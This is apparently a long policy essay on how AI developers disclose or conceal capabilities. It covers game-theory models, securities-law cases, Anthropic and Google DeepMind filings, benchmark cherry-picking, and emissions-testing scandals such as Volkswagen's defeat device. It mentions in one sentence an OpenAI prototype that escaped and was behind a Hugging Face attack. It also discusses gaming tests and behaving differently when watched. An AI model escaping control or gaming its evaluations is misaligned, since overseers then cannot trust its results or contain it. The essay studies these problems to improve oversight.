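*Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) models a leading firm that can choose to publish an intermediate result before a follower decides whether to continue. Publishing suggests that the leader is committed to the project, which may persuade the follower to quit, but it also gives the follower some of the leader's knowledge.

Let x be a firm's intermediate result, K the cost of finishing, and α the fraction of its innovation's value that a firm keeps if both finish. A result of x leads to a final innovation worth (1 + x)/2 on average. A firm facing an active rival should therefore continue only if α(1 + x)/2 is at least K, which means:

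x ≥ 2K/α − 1

If K is 0.6 and α is 0.8, the follower needs a result of at least 0.5 to continue. If it expected the leader to quit, it could keep the full value and would need only 0.2. A follower with a result of 0.3 will therefore continue if it thinks the leader has given up, and quit if it learns that the leader is continuing.

Now suppose the leader publishes a result of 0.8. If the follower can use the publication to close a fifth of the gap between them, its own result rises to 0.4, and it still quits. If it can close half the gap, its result rises to 0.55, and it stays in the race because the leader published.

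Gill finds that when finishing a project costs little and competition is weak, disclosure can't drive the follower out, so the leader discloses nothing. When costs are high, disclosure deters the follower. At intermediate costs, if competition is weak and the follower can learn a good deal from a publication, the leader publishes fairly promising results and hides its best ones. A regulator relying on voluntary publication in such a market would see the fairly promising results but miss both the failures and the largest advances.

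If the follower already assumes that the leader will continue, the leader can deter it just as well without publishing anything. Gill's published version (2008) also emphasises this result.

Patents create another reason to publish. *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2005) explains that an invention has to improve on what is already public to be patented, so a firm that discloses its results makes the next patent harder to get. That prolongs the race, and the firm may still win it. The argument probably matters less for frontier AI, where being first with a product is valuable with or without a patent.

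A large prize can lead competitors to hide their progress. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, study firms that can either develop a product with existing technology or first look for a faster method. A firm that learns its rival has found the faster method may abandon its own search and rush to develop the product with existing technology. Kim and Poggi find that firms conceal the discovery when the prize is very large and the law strongly protects firms that were using an invention before someone else patented it. If developers believe the winner of the AI race will take most of the market, the size of the prize gives them a similar reason to hide a new training method.

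### A boast that anyone can copy

Gill's leader can disclose only its true result. An AI developer can also announce a lead it doesn't have.

In an invented example, a developer is equally likely to be leading or lagging, and only the developer knows which. A rival that keeps racing gains $60 million if the developer is lagging and loses $40 million if it is leading. If the rival believes the developer is leading with probability q, its expected gain from racing is 60 − 100q million dollars, so it gives up when q is above 60%. The developer gains $30 million if the rival gives up, whether or not the developer is leading.

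Without an announcement, q is 50% and the rival keeps racing. If a leading developer announces its lead and the rival believes it, the rival gives up. But a lagging developer can make the same announcement at no cost and, if believed, gain the same $30 million. Once the rival expects this, it learns nothing from the announcement, so q stays at 50% and even an honest leader can't deter it.

A demonstration can restore the leader's credibility if matching it would cost a lagging developer more than it would gain. For example, solving a hard public problem might cost the leader $5 million in computing and a lagging developer $40 million. If being taken for the leader is worth $30 million, the lagging developer won't try, so the rival can trust whoever succeeds. A launch event that cost either developer $5 million wouldn't show which one was ahead, because both would hold one.

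A developer could also make its claim more credible by arranging to lose something if the claim proved false. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which studies how states could show that they won't abuse a lead in AI, calls this "tying hands". A promised release date could work this way if missing it were expensive. Software companies have often announced products early. Gill cites a study of 123 important products from 1985 to 1995, of which 60% came out at least six months after they were announced. Competitors complained that Microsoft sometimes announced software it hadn't yet developed.

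Weak checks can make false boasts more believable. Suppose an outside tester exposes 40% of false boasts before the rival decides, and lagging developers face no other penalty. Of every 100 developers, 50 make a true boast and 30 make a false one that survives. Since 50 of the 80 surviving boasts are true, the rival now puts q at 62.5% and gives up. The tester has made true boasts credible, but 30 of the 50 lagging developers also get away with false ones. To stop them boasting, the tester would have to catch more of them, or an authority would have to fine those the tester caught. With a fine of $30 million, a one-in-two chance of exposure is enough, since an exposed developer also loses the $30 million gain.

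A boast can also fail because rivals believe it. In 1957, the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev said his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States responded by building faster. By 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Americans might have held back if Soviet leaders had backed their claims with evidence, but with so few missiles they had little to show. Even real evidence may not make a rival give up. The Soviet Union proved its ability by launching the satellite Sputnik, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.

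### What AI companies have shown and withheld

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement resembles the costly demonstration. The company said the model responsible was "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", its newest public system, and it had a proof to support the claim. A proof is good evidence here because mathematicians can check it without learning how the company trained the model, so it gives rivals little to copy.

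OpenAI's claimed math breakthrough is weaker evidence of what the model did alone. Axios reported questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that OpenAI denied all the allegations. Neither account shows that OpenAI wanted to discourage competitors, and it could equally have wanted scientific credit or investors' attention.

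Anthropic announced one model's capabilities early but withheld some details. On 7 April 2026, it disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Ding recounts that the company restricted access to the model, started a project to help defenders repair their systems, and shared details of unrepaired flaws only through coordinated disclosure. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

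The need to protect software explains both the warning and the missing details, so a competitive motive is only an inference. OpenAI soon expanded its own cybersecurity access programme for trusted users, but this may not have been a reaction to Anthropic's news. The programme had existed since February, and Ding notes that public records can't establish whether the news changed OpenAI's release schedule.

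Deliberate hiding is harder to document because, when it succeeds, it leaves no public trace. Outsiders learned of the OpenAI prototype behind the Hugging Face attack only because it escaped. But companies don't normally announce research prototypes, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence that it was hiding this one from rivals. The low cost DeepSeek reported for V3 may have unsettled competitors, but whether DeepSeek intended that is also unclear.

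### Keeping reports away from rivals

If fear of rivals keeps developers silent, an authority could promise not to show rivals their reports. Ding estimates the benefit of such a promise using the model in which a rival can infer something about a laboratory's progress from its safety warning. Because the warning rests on verified evidence of danger, the rival also learns that rushing is riskier.

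The rival can't profitably speed up after every warning unless the rewards for warning are large. If it did, most advanced laboratories would stop publishing, the remaining warnings would come mainly from less advanced ones, and there would be little to catch up with. It therefore speeds up only some of the time. Ding then adds a confidential channel that reaches fewer defenders but is invisible to the rival. With invented figures, the results are:

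| | Public warnings only | Public and confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report their evidence | 18% | 31% |
| Other laboratories that report their evidence | 28% | 33% |
| Public warnings after which the rival speeds up | 61% | 8% |
| Fall in accident probability, in percentage points | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Paying laboratories more to publish works less well. With a much larger reward and no confidential channel, the share that report rises to 33% of advanced laboratories and 50% of the others, but the rival speeds up after every public warning. Accidents then become more likely than if nobody could warn.

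These results support confidential reporting of already verified evidence, since Ding assumes that laboratories can withhold evidence but can't fake it. If a regulator receives an unverified summary in confidence, the people best able to contradict it don't see it. A rival with a similar model and computing power would know if a reported score was implausibly low, and an investor might remember hearing a much higher one. Ding suggests that an oversight body or outside evaluator hold mandatory, confidential logs of evaluations, which it could compare with what laboratories publish. The logs would reveal missing results if the developer had logged every test.

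Publishing only combined industry figures may not keep a developer's own figure from its rivals. If the total covers two companies, each can subtract its own number to work out the other's. With more companies, individual figures are harder to work out, but rivals and investors also can't see a false one to dispute it.

If reports are published after a delay, outsiders can still scrutinize them. Patent law offers a precedent. The United States began publishing patent applications by default 18 months after filing, and *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* found that this reduced duplicated research. But in AI, an 18-month delay could give a developer time to understate a model's abilities, sell the model and replace it before anyone outside the regulator read the report.

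A long delay in revealing new capabilities could also make developers less willing to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that share the risk of a disaster if AI capabilities get ahead of safety research. Each may hold back voluntarily if it can see that the other is doing the same. If new capabilities stay hidden, a firm can speed up and build a lead before its rival responds. Suppose safety research advances at half the speed at which the firms could develop AI, and both firms have kept to that pace. A firm that secretly goes at full speed for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work, and one that does so for a year gains twice that lead.

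A delay of a few weeks or months would limit that lead and let rivals and investors read the report while the model was still in use, when they could test some of its claims. Charnock and colleagues propose a similarly short delay for telling the public about internal models.

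## What developers tell investors and what they tell regulators

Developers have a strong reason to sound capable to investors. On 17 November 2026, two days before its shares began trading, Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million of them at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Each extra dollar on the share price was worth about $800 million to the company, whereas California can fine a developer at most $1 million for a violation of SB 53. But securities law punishes false statements to investors more heavily than AI laws punish false statements to regulators, so a company raising money has to be careful what it tells investors.

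### Why a boast and a warning can both be lawful

Rule 10b-5, the main American ban on securities fraud, covers false statements of material fact and half-truths, which mislead by leaving something out. It applies to private companies that sell shares as well as to listed ones. Investors who sue must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that complete silence doesn't violate the part of the rule that bans misleading statements. SB 53's ban probably doesn't cover complete silence either.

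A company that offers shares to the public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including risk factors that describe what makes the investment speculative or risky. If the statement contains a material falsehood or omits a required fact, investors can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The SEC reviews the statement but doesn't vouch for it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

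Forecasts get more protection. Under a 1995 law, a company that already reports to the SEC can usually defeat a private lawsuit over a failed forecast if it gave meaningful warnings alongside the forecast, or if the investors can't prove it knew the forecast was false. Disclosing frightening risks can therefore help protect a company that makes optimistic forecasts. The law excludes initial public offerings, so Google's parent Alphabet can use it for its forecasts, but Anthropic couldn't use it for its prospectus. However, courts have a similar doctrine that does cover these offerings.

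Vague praise rarely leads to liability, because courts assume that reasonable investors don't rely on it. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes Google's new model as "our next era of frontier intelligence", a phrase nobody could prove false. But someone with a company's records could check a claim that AI writes more than 75% of its code.

Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, a sincere opinion in a registration statement can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. For example, a company that wrote "we believe our model is below the danger threshold" could be liable if it had never tested the model.

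Warnings can also mislead. In 2018, Google found that a flaw in its social network Google+ had exposed users' private data. In two quarterly reports filed afterward, its parent company, Alphabet, referred investors to its earlier warnings about possible privacy problems and said there had been no material changes. Investors sued, and in 2021 a federal appeals court let the case continue, partly because a warning that something might happen can mislead if it has already happened. In 2024, Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing.

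A company can be both enthusiastic and alarming in the same document. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The same filing put the company's purchase commitments and leases at about $895 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) notes the warning that customers can cut their usage relatively quickly while Anthropic still owes minimum payments. Both the revenue figure and the warning can be accurate, since the first describes past results and the second concerns the future.

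### Anthropic's account of its own acceleration

Anthropic's filings can also be compared with its safety reports. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the pace it would have without significant help from AI, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

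| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic wrote about the threshold or the pace |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Research has sped up by less than a factor of two, so the threshold is not met |
| 26 October | Registration statement | It "may not identify a significant acceleration" until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has missed an acceleration in the past |
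| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall progress |

The system card and the second amendment can both be true, although they look contradictory, because the card assesses one model while the amendment concerns where the company expects its research to go. Zinner (2026) makes this point in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, which compares the versions.

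The change on 2 November is consistent with the reasoning in the Alphabet case. Anthropic may have revised its warning that it "may not" notice an acceleration because that wording could have misled investors if the company had already missed one.

The August report was accurate but not very informative. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment" than before. METR, the independent evaluator, read the unredacted version and thought the public one understated the acceleration. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Anthropic had written "less than a factor of 2", which was correct but would also have described a factor of 1.2, and a reader would think the threshold was much further away at 1.2 than at 1.97. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company hadn't crossed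 the threshold by mid-July.

METR published a newer assessment on 5 November, after Anthropic had given it about 11 weeks of internal data and let it interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The range was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the assessment, read it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

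Investors still couldn't check the 10 November determination. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them, and its redactions kept METR from publishing some forecasts. It said the redactions removed information that could speed up other developers, but they also limited what investors and the public could learn.

On other risks, the two sets of documents differ mainly in scope. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In October, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Both statements can be true if later systems are much more dangerous than today's models, but someone who read only one of the documents could misunderstand the company's overall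 view.

Investors would have learned more about what Anthropic's models could do in biology from its August risk report than from its prospectus. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the prospectus as warning that misuse in biology "could result in even greater harm" than cyberattacks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic wrote in the risk report that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but didn't meet its threshold for novel weapons. It had rewritten that threshold to require that a model functionally substitute for scarce human expertise.

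Mills called the prospectus "unusually candid", but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Both judgments are defensible, since Anthropic was much more candid than other companies are in a prospectus, but perhaps less candid than its own leaders are elsewhere. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

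### Google DeepMind's two accounts of self-improvement

Google DeepMind gave two accounts of its progress within about two months. Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the laboratory reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. It said its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

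In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors, as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). "Major factor" may not be his own wording. Faridi's *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which covers the same remarks as reported by the Financial Times, says he called it a "significant factor".

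The two accounts could both be right, because AI can contribute a lot to progress without making it faster. Suppose a laboratory's index rises by 10 points a quarter, all from work by people. A year later the remaining problems are harder, so people add only 6 points a quarter and AI adds 4. The index is rising no faster than before, but AI now produces 40% of the gain, and progress would have slowed without it.

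Timing may also explain part of the difference. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. If that involvement sped up research, the benefit might not appear in test scores until later models, such as those Google released in October and November. The interview also covered the faster pace of releases, but a company can release models more often without its best model improving any faster.

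The explanations of Argon's score are harder to reconcile. If Kavukcuoglu meant Argon's gains, he emphasised a cause that the safety report apparently didn't credit, though a "major factor" need not be the only one. Google could settle the matter by publishing its index for the later models, with an estimate of how they would have scored without AI's help.

Each account suited its audience, because reporting a speed-up could oblige Google to add protections under its own safety framework, while investors might welcome a speed-up at a company planning to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year. The difference is a reason to ask for the data, but it is weak evidence of misreporting, since an honest company might also emphasise different things to engineers and journalists. An investor lawsuit would probably fail on present evidence, because the phrase "major factor" is too vague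 to disprove.

### Enforcement against AI washing

AI washing means misleading investors or customers about what a company's AI is or does. The SEC's best-known cases involve much simpler claims than Google's:

| Company and date | What the authorities alleged | Money involved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, March 2024 | The investment adviser claimed that its AI used clients' data to choose investments, when it did not | $225,000 penalty | Settled without admitting or denying the findings |
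| Global Predictions, March 2024 | It falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and misrepresented its AI forecasts | $175,000 penalty | Settled without admitting or denying the findings |
| Presto Automation, January 2025 | It misled investors about its system for taking drive-through orders, which relied first on another company's technology and later on human help with most orders | No penalty | Order to stop violating the law, settled without admitting or denying the findings |
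| Nate, April 2025 | Founder Albert Saniger told investors that AI completed purchases in the company's shopping app, when contract workers did | More than $42 million raised from investors | Civil and criminal fraud charges against Saniger |

None of these companies was a frontier developer; they used AI, or claimed to, in ordinary products. Investigators in the Nate case could ask whether a person or a program had completed each purchase, and prosecutors alleged that the real automation rate was effectively zero. A dispute with a frontier developer would more likely be about how well a model performs, under what conditions and compared with what.

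Customers have some protection too. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. Workado had to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. An outside test could settle whether the 98% claim was true because customers had access to the product.

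California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI comes closer to an AI-washing case against a frontier developer. It alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, though not about its models' capabilities. OpenAI disputes the allegation.

### Choosing which scores to publish

A developer can exaggerate without publishing a false number. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The site publicly ranks models based on these votes. Some developers could test unreleased versions there in private and publish only the results they liked. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the months before it released Llama 4.

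Testing many variants raises the best score even if none of them is better than the others. If 27 variants are equally good but chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points above the true value on average. More votes after release would gradually correct that error, but they wouldn't correct the choice of a variant that happened to suit the site's voters and was no better at other work.

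Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%. A developer can use this data to train a model for the kinds of questions that Arena users ask.

When Meta released Llama 4, it advertised a high Arena score for an "experimental chat version" of one model, Llama 4 Maverick. When LMArena, which operates the Arena site, added the ordinary version, it ranked much lower. Meta had labelled the advertised version as experimental, but LMArena said the company should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please the site's voters.

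LMArena tightened its policy after that episode. It disputed parts of Singh and colleagues' analysis and rejected their proposal to publish every private result, arguing that outsiders couldn't test unreleased models, but said it would change how it chose models for comparison. The reforms dealt with labels and sampling, but developers could still withhold their weaker private results.

Developers also choose carefully what to include in launch announcements. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an automated audit, counted 19 rows in Google's comparison of Gemini 4 Argon with three rival models. Argon led in 13, tied in one and trailed in five, and Google ran Argon's test itself for ten of the rows. Publishing the five losses makes the table more credible, but an independent index put Argon only 1.9 points ahead of a model that Google had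 left out.

In theory, a selective table of scores could be a half-truth under Rule 10b-5. Investors would have to show that the missing scores were important enough to affect their decisions. That would be difficult in a case against Meta, which earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, but easier against a company whose main product is the model.

### The FTC's investigation

The FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC can act on a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers even if no investor lost money, and it doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone. For a first deceptive claim, it can usually obtain an order but not a fine.

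On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, was preparing to demand documents and testimony about the safety of the companies' models. By 15 October, the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (Washenko, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), citing CBS News, reports that the agency also planned to request information from METR. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately comment.

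The FTC hasn't publicly identified any statement that it considers deceptive. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) describes a broad inquiry into danger to consumers, so it could focus on harmful products as much as on false claims. An investigation is also not a finding of wrongdoing. If the FTC does examine safety claims, it could compare what the companies told customers with internal test results that California has no routine right to see.

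Ferguson has also accused AI companies of exaggerating danger. He said they were trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would form a "moat" against smaller competitors. A company can have that motive and still be right about the danger, so investigators would need to know what its own tests had shown by the time it gave the warning.

### Whether liability to investors improves reports to regulators

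A company that has to be truthful with investors may find it risky to tell a regulator something different. Alphabet kept a flaw in Google+ from the public for months. An internal memo had warned that disclosing it would probably bring "immediate regulatory interest", the Wall Street Journal reported in 2018. Alphabet later had to pay investors who said it had hidden the flaw from them.

Anthropic's filings offer some support for this idea. The company disclosed its determination about the pace of research in a securities filing, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. But METR had been studying Anthropic's data since August and was about to publish, so the company might have updated its account even without a share sale. The filing came on 2 November, three days before METR's assessment, and doesn't establish which pressure mattered more.

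Securities law also makes companies disclose information that AI laws don't require. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that SpaceX's prospectus records an agreement to sell computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. California doesn't require developers to report how much computing they buy. But the payments don't show how much of that capacity was used to train a particular model.

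Investor liability works less well for dangers that fall mainly on people other than investors. A prospectus has to cover risks to the investment, but a disaster may harm the public far more than shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for that reason. The existing prospectus is also too long. Anthropic's risk factors ran to more than four times as many words as Meta's had in 2012, and a company that warns of almost everything gives little idea of which risks are likely.

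A dangerous capability can also be a selling point. A model that finds serious software flaws is dangerous but valuable to anyone defending a network. The same applies to AI-accelerated research. Anthropic treats a doubling in the pace of research as a safety threshold, while Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan. Investors may therefore reward a developer for reporting a dangerous capability, which makes hiding one less attractive but could also tempt the developer to announce one too early.

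A warning is more convincing when the company gives something up by making it. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in safety tests, forgoing the model's revenue in the meantime. Anthropic's determination committed it to less. Once the company meets the threshold, its policy calls for closer monitoring of AI development, more security research and further reports. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

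Investors didn't seem alarmed by the determination. Nine days later, Anthropic went public at $83 a share, above the range it had proposed that week, according to the Associated Press. But investors had other reasons to buy, including revenue that had grown twelvefold in a year, so the price can't show whether they ignored the warning, accepted the risk or took it as good news.

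## What emissions scandals show

Most accusations against AI developers are unresolved, so it is hard to know how often they misreport. The record on emissions is longer. Carmakers and power companies have reported their own pollution for decades, and outsiders have sometimes measured it and got very different results.

### Volkswagen's two sets of results

A carmaker that sells in the United States has to certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that its vehicles meet emission limits, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* from the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator. The official test for nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, took place in a laboratory. A driver took the car through a fixed sequence of speeds on rollers while instruments analysed the exhaust. The nitrogen oxide limit for Volkswagen's diesel cars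 was about 0.04 grams per kilometre.

Volkswagen installed software in its cars' engine computers that turned the pollution controls fully on only during an emissions test. The software could detect a test because the test's driving sequence was public and driving on rollers differs from driving in traffic. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Running the controls fully costs money, since some types use extra fuel and others use a fluid that the owner has to refill.

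The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, exposed the gap by accident. According to Thiruvengadam (2019), who worked on the study, the ICCT wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could achieve low emissions, and it expected cars built for the stricter American limits to prove this. It hired West Virginia University to test three such cars, with an award of about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

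For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues loaded portable instruments into three cars and drove them on highways, in cities and through hills. One car exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both as Volkswagens. In CARB's laboratory, the same two cars emitted about half the limit or less. The third car stayed at or below the limit on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold in the hills.

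Neither measurement would have revealed much alone. The two Volkswagens would have seemed compliant in the laboratory, and the road results might have meant only that real driving is harder on a car than the official test. Officials in Europe already knew that diesel cars polluted more on the road, and the European Commission had a working group preparing a road test, as ICCT (2014) noted. The American results were more suspicious because the same cars had passed easily in the laboratory. Even so, Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars and accused nobody of cheating. On 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the researchers submitted their report, Volkswagen admitted using a "defeat device".

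The American case covered about 590,000 vehicles. Worldwide, roughly eleven million vehicles had the engine type at issue, according to Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2025*. The company agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion in the United States. Bloomberg Law's *VW Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO* (2025) puts the scandal's total cost to the company at more than €30 billion, including recalls, settlements and lawsuits.

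That is about €2,700 for each of the eleven million cars. If Volkswagen had foreseen a loss of that size, put the chance of detection at one in ten and expected to keep its savings, cheating would have been worthwhile only if it saved more than €270 a car. But the company apparently didn't expect to lose nearly that much. Volkswagen writes that even in the summer of 2015, the people handling the matter expected costs similar to those in earlier cases at other carmakers, partly because a law firm had advised that the authorities had settled such cases amicably. Volkswagen has an interest in this account, because it helps explain why the company didn't warn investors sooner. If the account is true, the eventual penalty was large enough to deter cheating but failed to do so because the company didn't expect it.

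Volkswagen also maintains that the software was unlawful only under American law and that its management board didn't know about it until 2015. In May 2025, a German court convicted four managers of fraud, and all four have appealed.

A week after it announced the violations, the EPA told manufacturers in a letter to expect tests under normal driving conditions in addition to the standard ones (EPA, 2015). The letter cited a power that the agency already had under its rules. Carmakers could therefore no longer count on knowing every test in advance. The EU introduced a new laboratory test in 2017 and added the road test that its working group had been preparing.

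### The fuel figures that drifted from reality

Carmakers could also get flattering results without illegal software. Until 2007, no European policy depended directly on a car's official fuel consumption. The EU then announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each carmaker's new cars. It calculated those emissions from the official fuel figures, and several countries began to tax cars on the same basis. If carmakers had changed nothing, they would have faced fines averaging €1,250 a car.

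Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies*, compared the official figures with fuel-card records from about 266,000 Dutch drivers, who entered their mileage whenever they filled up. They defined the gap for each car as:

(road consumption − official consumption) / official consumption

If a car's official figure is 4 litres per 100 kilometres but it uses 6 on the road, the gap is 50%. The average gap was about 12% for cars released in the late 1990s and almost 55% for those released in 2014. Between 2006 and 2014, average official consumption fell from 6.2 litres to less than 4, but road consumption only fell to 5.9. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the apparent improvement since the policy began was false.

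The rules left carmakers a good deal of room to manipulate the official tests. The laboratories that ran the tests depended on carmakers for their income, and no rule expressly barred carmakers from submitting modified cars. According to media and industry accounts that Reynaert and Sallee cite, carmakers removed optional equipment, taped over seams in the bodywork and overinflated the tyres. They could also tune an engine to perform well at the test speeds.

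Reynaert and Sallee couldn't watch the tests, so they infer gaming from when the gap grew. They also had no unaffected carmakers for comparison. Most of their drivers had company cars and didn't pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. That could raise the gap in every year, but it wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew so much. After controls for the model, the season and the distance driven, the gap still rose by 34 to 41 percentage points. It grew for all ten brands they compared, so this looks more like an industry-wide practice than cheating by a few companies.

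Reynaert and Sallee found that car buyers gained from gaming, even when the official figures fooled them. To meet the limit honestly, carmakers would have had to push customers towards more efficient models that they liked less. Gaming let carmakers avoid much of the cost of doing this and charge lower prices. In the simulations, those lower prices were worth far more to buyers than accurate labels. The loss fell on everyone affected by the extra carbon dioxide, and Reynaert and Sallee valued the difference between apparent and actual reductions at $1.2 billion a year. They also found that the regulation roughly tripled what a single firm gained by gaming the test while its competitors were honest.

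Customers may therefore do little to keep a company's reports to regulators honest. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, a second audience keeps a company honest only if the lie that the company wants to tell the first audience would hurt its standing with the second. A low fuel consumption figure pleased both regulators and buyers. An AI developer that underreports its model's capabilities can at least lose investors, although its customers might welcome a model that is released sooner and refuses fewer requests.

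The new laboratory test narrowed the gap but did not close it. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) used readings from about 8 million cars, taken by the fuel meters that the EU has required in every new car with an engine since 2021. It found that combustion cars registered in 2021 emitted 18% more than their official value, and those registered in 2023 emitted 19% more. Plug-in hybrids from 2023 emitted about five times their official value, mainly because the official calculation assumes that people drive them on electricity much more than they do.

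Accurate data on plug-in hybrids' emissions hasn't been enough to correct the official figures. The EU plans to adjust its calculation in 2027, but a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend later corrections, according to electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026).

### Chinese power stations and a satellite

In July 2014, China tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide from existing coal power stations. In most areas, the limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust gas. In "key regions", which were more polluted and populous, it fell to 50. Monitors in the chimneys recorded the concentration every hour, and power companies uploaded the readings to public websites.

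For *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018) collected these readings for 256 plants in four provinces from November 2013 to July 2016. Average reported concentrations fell by 13.9% after the deadline. Karplus and colleagues then compared the readings with a NASA satellite's measurements of sulphur dioxide in the air. Because the satellite can't distinguish one plant's emissions from those of its neighbours, they used 35 plants that each accounted for at least half of the power capacity within 35 kilometres.

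| Estimated change after July 2014 | New limit of 200 | New limit of 50 (key regions) |
|---|---|---|
| Plants' own monitors | −32.5 | −50.9 |
| Satellite | −20.8 | +0.4 |

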